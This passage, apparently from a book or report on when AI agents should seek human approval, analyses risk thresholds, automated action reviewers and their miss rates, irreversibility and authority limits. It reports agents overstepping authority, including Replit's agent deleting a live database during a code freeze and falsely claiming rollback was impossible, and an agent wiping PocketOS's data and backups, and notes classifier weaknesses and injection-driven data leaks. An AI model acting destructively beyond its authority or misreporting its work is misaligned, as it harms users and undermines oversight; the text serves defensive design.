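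### Harm that builds up in small amounts

A limit that applies to each action separately doesn't restrict their total. Under the €500 limit, an agent could pay one supplier €400 fifty times, €20,000 in total, without once requesting approval. This could happen by accident, for example if the same pricing error were repeated on every invoice.

The harness need not ask about each small action individually, because asking can cost more than the harm it prevents. Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing a $500 loss, and a human reviewer would catch 60% of the harmful actions. Asking then costs $1 and prevents 30 cents of harm on average.

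Reviewing actions together can change whether review is worthwhile. If the harness holds ten actions and a person can check the batch at a cost of $2, the review prevents $3 of expected harm. Small harms can also be worse together than their sum suggests. A firm might absorb one €400 error but not fifty, and several pieces of information that are harmless separately might together identify a customer. The risks may also be linked. If one payment to an account is fraudulent, the others probably are too.

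A running total addresses this by adding each proposed action to the earlier ones and comparing the sum with a limit. If the owner sets a limit of €2,000 a month per supplier, the sixth payment of €400 waits for her approval. The request has to show the first five payments, because the sixth looks ordinary by itself. By then the agent has already spent €2,000, so the running total limits the loss but doesn't prevent it.

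A running total for each supplier misses small losses spread across many suppliers, but ordinary business will soon push a single total for all payments over the threshold. The total also has to carry over between sessions and between agents, or each new session or agent starts from zero.

When actions have no price, the harness can count events. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes such a counter in Codex, where an automated reviewer approves or denies actions. Codex interrupts the agent after three consecutive denials, or ten among the last fifty reviews in the same turn. This stops an agent that keeps proposing actions the reviewer rejects, but because it only counts denials, it can't detect damage that builds up through approved actions.

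### How many requests can one person handle?

The asking rule applies to each request separately, but all the requests take up the same person's time. Suppose a reviewer can spend half an hour a day on approvals and takes 33 seconds over each, the median for the consequence view that Hossain and colleagues tested. If her agents propose 2,000 actions a day, she can answer 54 requests, so the threshold has to be high enough that she sees at most 2.7% of the actions, even if 10% of them qualify under the rule.

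Pietraszek's model, described in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), minimises costs while keeping the share of cases on which the classifier abstains below a cap. An agent can apply this idea by ranking actions by the net benefit of asking and sending the reviewer only the highest-ranked ones she has time for. If requests take different amounts of time, the ranking should use the benefit per minute.

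Sending a reviewer more requests may stop helping before she runs out of time, because the share of harmful actions she catches falls as requests increase. If that share drops from 17% to 5%, she has to see 3.4 times as many harmful actions to stop the same number. The requests that a lower threshold adds are also less likely to be harmful than the ones she already gets. Past some point, lowering the threshold means she stops less harm in total.

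*RADAR at Meta* (2026), a blog post on the company's automated code review, reports that code changes per developer rose 51% while reviewers' capacity stayed flat. It says that Meta's system, which scores changes by risk, had approved and merged more than 331,000 of them, and that these caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of human-reviewed code. That is a poor comparison if the system handled the safer changes and left the riskier ones to people.

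Better boundaries can reduce the number of approval requests without raising the threshold. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach, so many actions inside it need no approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot of OpenAI's own use of Codex in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user. An automated reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, so three cases reached a person.

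The person can manage those three requests but sees none of the harmful actions that the automated reviewer wrongly approved. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, meaning actions beyond what the task authorised. The reviewer doesn't examine actions inside the sandbox. OpenAI recommends that users with too many routine requests adjust the sandbox, for instance by giving the agent access to one more folder, before they loosen the reviewer's standards.

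### How Anthropic's automated reviewer works

The automated reviewer in Claude Code applies something like a risk threshold, although it outputs a decision rather than a probability. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering account describes three routes an action can take.

Claude Code keeps tools that can't change anything, such as file search, on an allowlist and runs them immediately. Users can add their own rules, but it suspends very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python script. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, on the reasoning that developers can inspect them later in the project's version history. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project, goes to a separate model, the classifier.

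The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage examines the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. Anthropic left out the explanations so that an agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, if the agent deletes a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

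Anthropic measured the rate of mistaken blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and the rate of misses on 52 real cases of overreach. The last two columns of this table apply those rates to a hypothetical 10,000 actions, ten of which are harmful.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | False blocks | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | about 849 | about 9 |
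| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | about 40 | about 8 |

Even with a false-block rate of 0.4%, about five of every six blocks are mistaken, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to one. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, every 10,000 actions would produce about 40 false blocks and at most one correct one.

The second stage removes about 809 false blocks and lets through roughly one more harmful action. If a person had to check each flag at $1, the second stage would be worthwhile when the harm costs $500 but not when it costs $10,000. This is an argument for a stricter standard when more is at stake.

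The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

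Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks. Anthropic strengthened it in response, and the miss rate across Apollo's test sets fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never had access to some of the attacks, so the improvement wasn't limited to known examples. The 7% can't be compared with the earlier 17%, because deliberate attacks and an agent's own overreach are different problems. Anthropic also warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use.

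*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, found much worse results on tasks where the user's goal was clear but its limits were not. The test covered 253 actions that changed something, and the system missed 81% of those that went too far. More than a third of the 253 were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never examined. Of the 160 it did examine, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous tasks on purpose, so these rates don't contradict Anthropic's, but they show how much a published error rate depends on the mix of tasks. They also cast doubt on the assumption that edits inside the project are low-risk.

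When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try something safer, so a false block often leads to just one retry. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, twenty false blocks would take about 5,000 actions. Three false blocks in a row would almost never happen by chance, so three consecutive blocks probably mean that the agent keeps trying the same thing or that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

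Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, lists the same two limits, which users can't change. The user can resume automatic review by approving the action that triggered the pause. Unattended runs have changed more. In March, Claude Code ended them at either limit because nobody was there to ask. Now it refuses the action and lets the agent continue, so an agent working overnight can pass the limit without anyone knowing until morning. Most edits inside the project still skip the classifier, but edits to certain protected files no longer do.

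### Cursor's auto-review

Cursor has made similar choices. Its system runs allowlisted calls first, sandboxes other shell commands where possible, and sends the rest to a classifier. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. The 4% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, which counts only mistaken blocks and comes from a different set of actions. Gomes and McPeak don't report a miss rate, so their figures measure how often the system interrupts people but not how much harm it prevents.

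Unlike Anthropic's classifier, Cursor's can open files before deciding. This helps when a command runs a script, but it also exposes the classifier to whatever someone has written in those files.

Cursor's engineers tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled actions from internal use, along with invented dangerous cases. In repeated runs, the classifier might allow the same action six times and block it four. The engineers took this as a sign that its instructions were unclear and rewrote them. Willison considers such inconsistency inherent in protections that rely on AI, and prefers a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. Cursor describes its approval modes as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary".

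Cursor made auto-review its recommended default on 29 May 2026, a week after it stopped offering new users the "Ask Every Time" mode. New users can still get that mode's behaviour with an empty allowlist. Cursor's *Run Modes* now lists Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the main classifier and Anthropic's Haiku as a fallback. In October, Cursor added an option to require approval before the agent reads files outside the user's workspace.

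Both products let users mark actions for human review, however risky the classifier rates them, but the guarantees differ. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule forces a prompt even when automatic review is on, provided the command matches the rule as written. In Cursor, a user can write that every command affecting her cloud account needs approval, but that instruction only makes the classifier more likely to block such commands. If it does block one, she gets a prompt only if the agent still considers the action worthwhile.

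## Why should irreversible decisions wait for a human?

A threshold balances the burden of asking a human against the loss a mistake would cause, which depends partly on whether anyone can undo the action. If the small firm's owner can reverse a mistaken payment, she loses a minute rather than the money. Under a rule about irreversible actions, the agent therefore goes ahead with whatever someone can undo and asks a human before doing anything else.

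### Degrees of irreversibility

Few actions are simply reversible or irreversible. Four degrees cover most cases:

| Degree | What undoing it achieves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technically undoable | Restores the earlier state exactly | Moving a file to an archive |
| Undoable at a cost | Restores an acceptable state for a known price | Booking a ticket that carries a cancellation fee |
| Undoable in part | Reduces the harm but leaves some of it | Sending an email, which a second email can correct but nobody can make unread |
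| Final | Nothing | Deleting the only copy of a file |

The first degree, exact restoration, is harder to reach than it looks. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for it. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever undoes the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A log of every deleted row meets the first condition, but not the second if whoever undoes the deletion lacks permission to write the rows back.

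Researchers disagree about how reversible common actions are. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, class a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible. Safin and Balta treat email as easy to reverse in one example, where an agent forwards incoming documents to departments of a public body and staff there can spot a wrong delivery. All three classifications are reasonable for the emails they cover, since a misdirected internal memo is only a nuisance, while a customer list sent to a competitor can't be taken back.

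Irreversibility is also different from severity. Emptying a folder of temporary files can't be undone, but it is harmless. Deleting a company's live database may be reversible, but the company's customers can't work until someone restores it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) therefore describes an approval gate that rates reversibility and impact separately. Under a rule based only on reversibility, the owner would have to approve every deletion of temporary files.

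Safin and Balta point out that approval doesn't make an action easier to undo. But the same action can be easier to undo in one browser or text editor than in another, so labelling "close tab" as simply reversible or irreversible would sometimes be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web pages, closed the tab without saving and then reopened it. In the versions they tested, text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

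### The value of keeping an option open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why irreversibility is a reason to wait. They considered projects that permanently destroy a natural area. If better information may arrive later, building now gives up the chance to use it. A planner who compares only the expected costs and benefits of building will therefore build too readily, even if she doesn't mind risk. The benefit of being able to decide later is called the *option value*.

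Suppose an action yields +30 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Waiting subtracts 2 from the payoff but reveals the outcome in advance, so the agent can drop the action if it would turn out badly. In the last row of this table, the agent acts immediately, but someone can undo the action before the loss occurs, which subtracts only 1.

| | If it would go well (60%) | If it would go badly (40%) | Expected value |
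|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once, with no undo | +30 | −20 | 10 |
| Wait, then decide | +28 | −2 | 16 |
| Act at once, undo if necessary | +30 | −1 | 17.6 |

Waiting for a human is better than acting at once when the action is irreversible, with an expected value of 16 versus 10. When the action is reversible, waiting is worse, at 16 versus 17.6. Waiting provides the same information in both cases, and the delay subtracts 2 from the expected value. Using that information avoids an expected loss of 8 (0.4 × 20) when the action is irreversible, but only 0.4 (0.4 × 1) when it is reversible.

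The same calculation works for partly reversible actions. If undoing an action loses *u*, including any harm that remains afterwards, acting at once is worth 18 − 0.4*u*, which falls below 16 when *u* is above 5. An email can go out immediately if correcting it would mean a loss of 1 in time and embarrassment, but it should wait if it would still do 10 worth of damage after a correction.

Waiting for a human before an irreversible action helps only if she learns something during the delay, so irreversibility alone doesn't justify a prompt. A human who approves whatever she sees only adds a delay, which lowers the value of the action from 10 to 8. If she stops a share *r* of the bad cases and never refuses a good one, waiting is worth 8 + 8*r*, which exceeds 10 only if she stops more than a quarter of the bad cases. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, which would not be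 enough. How much a human learns depends on what she does during the delay. The owner would probably discover the fraud by phoning the supplier about the new bank account, but might learn nothing from staring at the account number.

Waiting must also not have irreversible consequences of its own. If a contract renews at midnight unless the agent cancels it, waiting until morning commits the firm for another year. Similarly, if an agent finds a leaked password, an attacker may use it while the agent waits for approval. In the earlier example, waiting stops being worthwhile once the delay causes a loss of more than 8.

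A mistake can be undone only if someone notices it in time, so a reversible action that nobody checks is in practice irreversible. If the chance of noticing in time is *d*, acting at once is worth 10 + 7.6*d*, which beats waiting for perfect information only when *d* is above 79%.

Zhai and colleagues apply a similar idea to users who change their minds while an agent is working. Their definitions, rather than an experiment, imply that each irreversible step permanently removes some of the results the agent could still reach, however well it plans. They therefore suggest arranging work so that irreversible steps come late, when the user has had the most time to object. An agent organising a conference could draft the programme and reserve a cancellable room before it sends the invitations.

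### Who decides what counts as irreversible?

A harness can stop irreversible actions only if someone has labelled them. The tool's developer often supplies the first label. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi compared these marks with their own registry of tools, which has five classes ranging from no effect to irreversible. The marks and the registry differed for 118 of 481 tools. Under the approval policy they studied, using the developers' marks would have let 20 tools run without approval that needed it under the registry, and would have required approval for 41 tools that did not.

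The registry isn't a reliable source of correct ratings. Waghmare and Sufi drafted it with AI assistance. When Sufi later rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of the new ratings matched the registry's, and 67 were higher. The disagreements were partly about what to count, such as whether outsiders might notice a change and who could reverse it. A firm that adopts someone else's list of irreversible actions also accepts that list's judgments on those questions.

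How much work such a list creates depends on the agent's job. The registry labels 115 of the 203 tools that change anything as irreversible, although Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actual tool calls are. Waghmare and Sufi applied their policy to 1,209 recorded runs of harmless tasks from two benchmarks, such as booking travel and handling customer accounts. The policy would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. That number would be lower for strictly irreversible actions, because the policy also covers actions that someone can undo at a cost.

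Users tend to sort actions by type. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 69.2% were less likely to permit deletion than other actions, and 23.4% would never permit it. Sorting by type is a sensible default, but it is a poor guide to what someone can recover. A file deleted from a project with a complete version history can be restored. Overwriting a file that has no history destroys its contents just as deleting it would, though the request may be labeled only "edit".

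Labeling actions one at a time can also miss combinations that are irreversible. If a firm keeps two copies of its accounts, the agent can safely delete either one, but not both. A harness that labels "delete a copy" as reversible will allow both deletions unless it checks what is left before the second. Similarly, reading a customer file changes nothing, and fetching a web page seems harmless, but an agent that does both can put the customer's details in the page's address and so send them to whoever runs the site.

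Waghmare and Sufi's software includes a guard for this second pattern. Once an agent has read any data, the guard treats every action that could carry data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They tested it on 29 recorded attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. A simpler rule that required approval before every change, but not before reading, would have stopped 18 of those actions for approval. The guard would have stopped all 29, and it added only nine approval requests across the 1,209 harmless runs. It caught the 11 extra actions only because it treated web requests as a possible leak. The test did not measure whether a person would have refused the actions.

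An action can become harder to undo as other people make later changes. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, someone else then changed it, and the software restored the saved original, erasing the other person's work in all eight trials. A method that merged the versions kept the other person's changes when they were in a different paragraph from the agent's, but left the decision to a human when both had edited the same line. A backup that allows a clean undo within hours may therefore erase other people's work if it is restored days later.

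### Deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which builds software from a user's descriptions, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin was testing the agent at the time. Fortune (2025) reports that he had declared a freeze on changes and that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

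The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried it and got the data back. The agent's false statement could have prevented the recovery, because a user who believed it would have had no reason to try. SaaStr's own account lists the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback among the causes. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and giving the agent access to the documentation.

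A similar accident happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and the backups stored on the same storage volume with one API call to the hosting company, Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

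A volume deleted through Railway's website stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but one deleted through its API, the interface that programs use, was permanently gone at once. The agent used the API. A harness that treated deletions as reversible, based on how the website worked, would have let the agent's deletion through.

Even Railway's staff seem to have been unsure what they could recover. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), PocketOS first heard that its data was gone, but Railway then restored it, apparently in full. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the API call had made the backups look unavailable. Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters, but Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy it used to restore PocketOS's data.

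*Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's support forum, describes how another customer used the same API call that month and deleted the wrong one of two volumes. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread records no recovery. The two cases suggest that an agent's owner should classify a deletion as reversible only if the provider promises recovery, since she can't know in advance whether its engineers will find another copy.

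Some later accidents ended worse. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only part of the data. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reported the loss of a finished television season and months of work. These incidents can't show how often agents delete data or how often it is recovered, because dramatic losses get more attention than recoveries.

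### Teaching agents to recognise what they can't undo

Before language models could use tools, researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, began teaching agents to estimate reversibility. Eysenbach and colleagues, in *Leave no Trace* (2017), trained an agent to do a task and to return to its starting point. As it practises returning, the agent learns to estimate how well it could get back from any state. When that estimate drops too low, it stops the task and goes back while it still can.

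Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) used the order of events to estimate reversibility. Their system estimates which of two observations came first. If the order is easy to predict, the change between them is probably hard to reverse. An intact vase comes before a broken one, for example, but an open door can come before or after a closed one. The method needs no human labels, but habits can cause errors. If an agent always archives invoices after paying them, the order is predictable even though anyone could move the files back.

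Both methods learn from experience, which is safer in a simulation than in a company, where an agent might delete a database while learning what it can undo. Later systems for language-model agents therefore rely more on descriptions of tools. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a human expert records which tools reverse which others, under what conditions, and what is lost in the reversal. Before the agent changes anything, the software searches these records for a sequence of steps that would undo the change.

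Each step gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means a confident exact undo, a lower value can reflect a loss such as a cancellation fee, and 0 means no undo is possible. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, so one irreversible step makes the whole sequence score 0. POLAR blocks the action if the score is below 0.8. The result is easy to inspect because the software can show which step caused the refusal, but it depends on the accuracy of the expert's records, and an undo sequence may still fail after the software finds it.

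Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. In the airline tests, four of the six models improved, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the shop tests, the model that scored highest without any safeguard fell from 0.455 to 0.213 with POLAR. The scores measure task completion, so they don't show whether POLAR's blocks prevented harm.

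The losses probably occur because customers often want irreversible actions. If a customer asks a shop to cancel an order, an agent that refuses because it couldn't restore the order has failed her. An irreversible action needs better evidence that the user wants it, which is a reason to ask her. POLAR includes a mode that asks, but Kang and colleagues report comparative results only for the mode that refuses.

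### Making actions reversible

Designers can often make an action reversible so that nobody has to approve it in advance. With *soft deletion*, for example, the system hides the data and erases it only after a set period. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. Abdelwahab describes the aim as slowing down destructive actions so that no single click can permanently erase data.

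The delay before permanent deletion has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice a mistake. If the small firm's agent soft-deletes the invoice folder on Monday and the system keeps it for 48 hours, the folder is permanently deleted on Wednesday, two days before the owner reads her log. A two-week delay would give her time to find the mistake but use more storage. Soft deletion suits business records better than data a customer has asked the firm to erase, because soft-deleted data still exists.

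*Staging* puts the agent's work in a draft that has no effect until someone commits it. In Safin and Balta's version, the agent writes to a provisional record, and discarding a bad draft leaves the official record untouched. Railway lets its users collect changes to a project in this way, review them together and discard any they don't want. Staging also reduces the number of approval requests, because the agent can revise a draft twenty times and ask once. The final commit may still be irreversible, so a human should approve it. If the harness commits drafts automatically, staging only delays an irreversible action.

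*Delayed sending* does the same for messages and payments. If the harness holds an email for an hour, the owner can cancel it before anyone reads it. This gives her a veto, but the email still goes out if she is asleep for that hour. A longer hold gives her more time to cancel but slows the agent, so a harness might send routine answers after a few minutes and hold anything that accepts a contract until the next working day.

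Before an agent changes a file or database, the harness can save a copy. Waghmare and Sufi's rules treat a change to a private file as reversible only if the software confirms the copy before the agent acts. If the copy fails, the change counts as irreversible and waits for approval. The person who needs the copy must also be able to use it. Replit's *Data recovery* describes a tool that lets users restore a live database to an earlier point. When a user restores a scheduled backup, Replit keeps the replaced data, but a user who chose the wrong backup needs the company's support staff to get that data back.

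Saving a copy of a file so that a change can be undone can also remove a useful check. In Waghmare and Sufi's recorded runs, 15 additions to files qualified for this treatment, and the copies restored all 15 files exactly in simulation. But 14 of those additions came from runs in which an attacker had planted instructions, and with the copies in place, the harness would no longer have asked anyone about them. Even if an attacker's change is easy to reverse, the agent and its user will keep relying on it until someone checks the file.

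## What should happen when an agent reaches the limit of its authority?

An agent should not take an action it has no authority to take, even if the action is cheap, safe and easy to undo. Suppose the small firm's agent donated €5 to a local football club. The owner could easily bear the loss, and the club would probably refund it, but she never told the agent that it could give her money away.

An authority limit specifies in advance which tools and data the agent may use, which recipients it may contact, how much it may spend and how long it may act. If an action would exceed the limit, the harness blocks it and the decision goes to the human. The agent reports what it tried to do and which limit stopped it, then continues with any work that doesn't depend on the human's answer.

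After that Monday's mistakes, the owner might set these limits:

| | The agent may | The owner decides about |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read and send email, pay invoices, archive records | Deleting records |
| Data | Use invoices and supplier correspondence | Payroll and customer files |
| Recipients | Pay listed suppliers at listed account numbers | New suppliers and changed accounts |
| Sums | Spend up to €10,000 a month | Anything more |
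| Time | Act until 31 December | Everything after that, until she renews the authority |

Checking account numbers would have stopped the €4,800 payment, which got through because her first version of the limit checked only the supplier's name. The limit on tools would have saved the folder. The contract email is harder to stop because a harness can check an account number against a list, but it can't detect from an email's address that the text accepts a contract. The limit on data covers reading as well as acting, because an agent can't leak a file it has never read.

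### Limits and thresholds

A threshold depends on how much could go wrong, while an authority limit depends on what the human has permitted. A €4,000 payment to a supplier the owner has used for years may exceed her threshold but be within the agent's authority. A €5 donation the owner hasn't permitted is below any sensible threshold but outside the agent's authority.

When an agent reaches a limit of its authority, the owner decides whether it should have that power at all, and her answer may apply to later cases too. This differs from review above a threshold, where she checks whether a particular payment is correct. If the agent gets better at spotting fraud, she can reasonably raise the threshold, but it would still need her permission to make donations, however good its estimates became.

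She might let some payments above the threshold go out after a countdown unless she objects, but her silence should not extend the agent's authority. Otherwise, the agent could get past the limit by waiting an hour.

### Actual authority and least privilege

Under the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, a human agent has *actual authority* to do what she reasonably believes the principal wants, judging by the principal's words and conduct. This authority can be express or implied. An employee whose job is to pay invoices has implied authority to pay the bank's transfer fee, but not to take out a loan to cover the invoices. Because the test depends on the purpose of an instruction, it can resolve cases the instruction doesn't mention.

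In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out principles for protecting information, including *least privilege*, under which every program and user should have only the privileges their job requires. They also held that a system should refuse access unless someone has granted it, and should check every access. A computer can apply these rules by checking a list of permissions, without interpreting anyone's wishes, but because the check ignores those wishes, it can't determine whether a permitted operation serves the task.

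*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies these principles to agents and distinguishes holding a credential, such as a password or digital key, from having authority to use it for a particular action. This distinction mattered in Monday's fraud, because the agent had access to the firm's bank account and the fraudster, who had none, redirected the payment with a false email. Security researchers call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program with legitimate privileges uses them for someone who has none.

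Surapani and colleagues therefore want the system to consider two histories whenever an agent calls a tool: who passed authority to the agent, and where the content behind the action came from. The first history looks fine here because the owner had authorised payments to the supplier. The second would show that the new account number came from an outside email whose sender had no authority to change the supplier's account details.

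### Where should the limit lie?

If the limit is too tight, the owner has to make decisions the agent could have made better, and if it is too loose, the agent does things she wouldn't have wanted. Economists have studied this trade-off since Bengt Holmström's work in the 1970s. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) analyses a version in which a principal commits to a set of permitted decisions and a better-informed but biased agent picks its favourite.

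*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) sets out Holmström's simplest case. The agent observes a *state*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The principal can't observe the state but wants the decision to equal it. The agent wants the decision to be higher than the state by a fixed amount, *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and the one it wanted.

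Suppose the firm's agent orders stock, and the right order, in thousands of euros, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent knows the right amount from the sales records but prefers to order €300 too much, so *b* is 0.3. The owner hasn't read the records. She has three options:

- If she gives the agent full freedom, every order is 0.3 too high and the expected loss is 0.3², or 0.09.
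- If she decides alone, her best order is 0.5 and the expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.
- If she lets the agent order anything up to 0.7, the expected loss is 0.054.

With the cap, the agent orders 0.3 too much whenever the right order is below 0.4. This happens 40% of the time and adds 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.036 to the expected loss. In the other 60% of cases, the agent orders 0.7, which is off by at most 0.3. The squared error in these cases averages 0.03, which adds 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018.

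The best cap is 0.7. When the agent stops there, the owner knows only that the right order lies between 0.4 and 1, and with that information she would order the midpoint, 0.7, herself. For any bias *b* up to 0.5, the best cap is 1 − *b* and the expected loss is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³. If the bias is larger, she should ignore the agent and order 0.5.

| Agent's bias | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss if the owner decides alone |
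|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

When the bias is 0.1, the cap hardly matters, because the agent nearly agrees with the owner. At 0.3, the owner would rather decide alone than give the agent full freedom, but a capped agent is better for her than either option.

In exceptional cases, such as when the right order is €900, the €700 cap blocks a larger order that both the owner and the agent would prefer. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) explains why the principal should keep the cap anyway. If she allowed higher decisions, the agent would choose them too often.

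Unlike the principal in Holmström's model, the owner can investigate. Suppose the agent may ask to exceed €700, and she then reads the sales records and orders the right amount. The agent will ask only when the right order is above €700. Refusing all those requests would cause an average loss of 0.03 per request, so she should investigate them if doing so would cause her a smaller loss. But this won't reveal waste within the limit, because when the right order is €500, the agent will order €700 without asking, knowing that she would cut the order if asked.

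### What carries over to AI agents

The model supports giving an agent freedom within a boundary and tightening that boundary as the agent's aims diverge from the principal's. Alonso and Matouschek show that a single continuous range of permitted decisions is best when the agent's and principal's preferences are sufficiently aligned.

Anesi and Seidmann find that when only a few situations are possible, a simple cap may not be enough, and the principal may also need to forbid some middle options. For example, an agent that is too generous with refunds might pay half when the customer deserves nothing. If it can only give a full refund or none, it may correctly refuse, because a full refund seems excessive even to that agent.

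The assumption of a fixed bias is less suited to AI agents. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they may pursue a badly specified objective. That could lead an agent to order too much one day and too little the next. A firm is also unlikely to know the size of the bias. However, *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) finds that if the principal dislikes large errors strongly enough, one cap for all agents is best, whatever the distribution of their preferences.

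The model also assumes that the agent's preferred decision depends on the state. An agent under a fraudster's control might spend as much as it can. A cap of 0.7 would limit the damage, but the agent would order 0.7 every time, and the expected loss would be about 0.123, well above the 0.083 from the owner's uninformed guess. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) finds that when the agent's preferences ignore the state, the principal gains nothing from the agent's knowledge by permitting a range of decisions. The principal does better with a rule that leads either to the status quo or to an alternative, much as when a manager can only accept or reject a proposal.

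The formula 1 − *b* also requires knowing how likely each state is. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) removes that assumption and, for a constant bias, derives a rule that permits a fixed default decision and, after a gap, a range of decisions with randomly drawn boundaries. *Random Cap* (2026) finds that the principal gets the best guaranteed result against an imagined adversary by drawing the cap itself at random. It presents this as a benchmark, partly because a constant bias is a restrictive assumption. These results are a reason not to put much faith in a precisely calculated cap, even though few firms will want to draw their spending limits at random.

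A firm shouldn't rely on an agent to notice that it has reached the limit of its authority. Dykstra (2026) points out in *Accountable partial understanding* that outsiders can steer an agent through any document it reads, whereas manipulating an employee usually takes more effort. People also tend to say when they are out of their depth, while current models sound about equally fluent whether or not they have good grounds for what they write.

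### Allow, ask and deny rules

Three kinds of rule often set a coding agent's limits. An *allow* rule lets the harness run a matching action without approval, an *ask* rule makes it wait for a human, and a *deny* rule makes it refuse. A developer might allow the agent to run tests, make it ask before publishing code, and deny it access to the file that holds her passwords.

If two rules match the same action, the stricter one should apply. Otherwise a broad rule that allows all file reading would override the narrow one that protects the passwords. If no rule matches, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle implies that the harness should ask or refuse, since nobody has granted permission.

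An ask rule leaves the decision to the human, while a deny rule blocks the action without asking her until she changes the rule. A deny rule suits actions she would almost never want, because a prompt gives her a chance to approve one by mistake. Organisations can also use deny rules to limit their own staff. In Claude Code's automatic mode, Anthropic lets organisations add actions that the reviewer must never approve, even when a user requests them.

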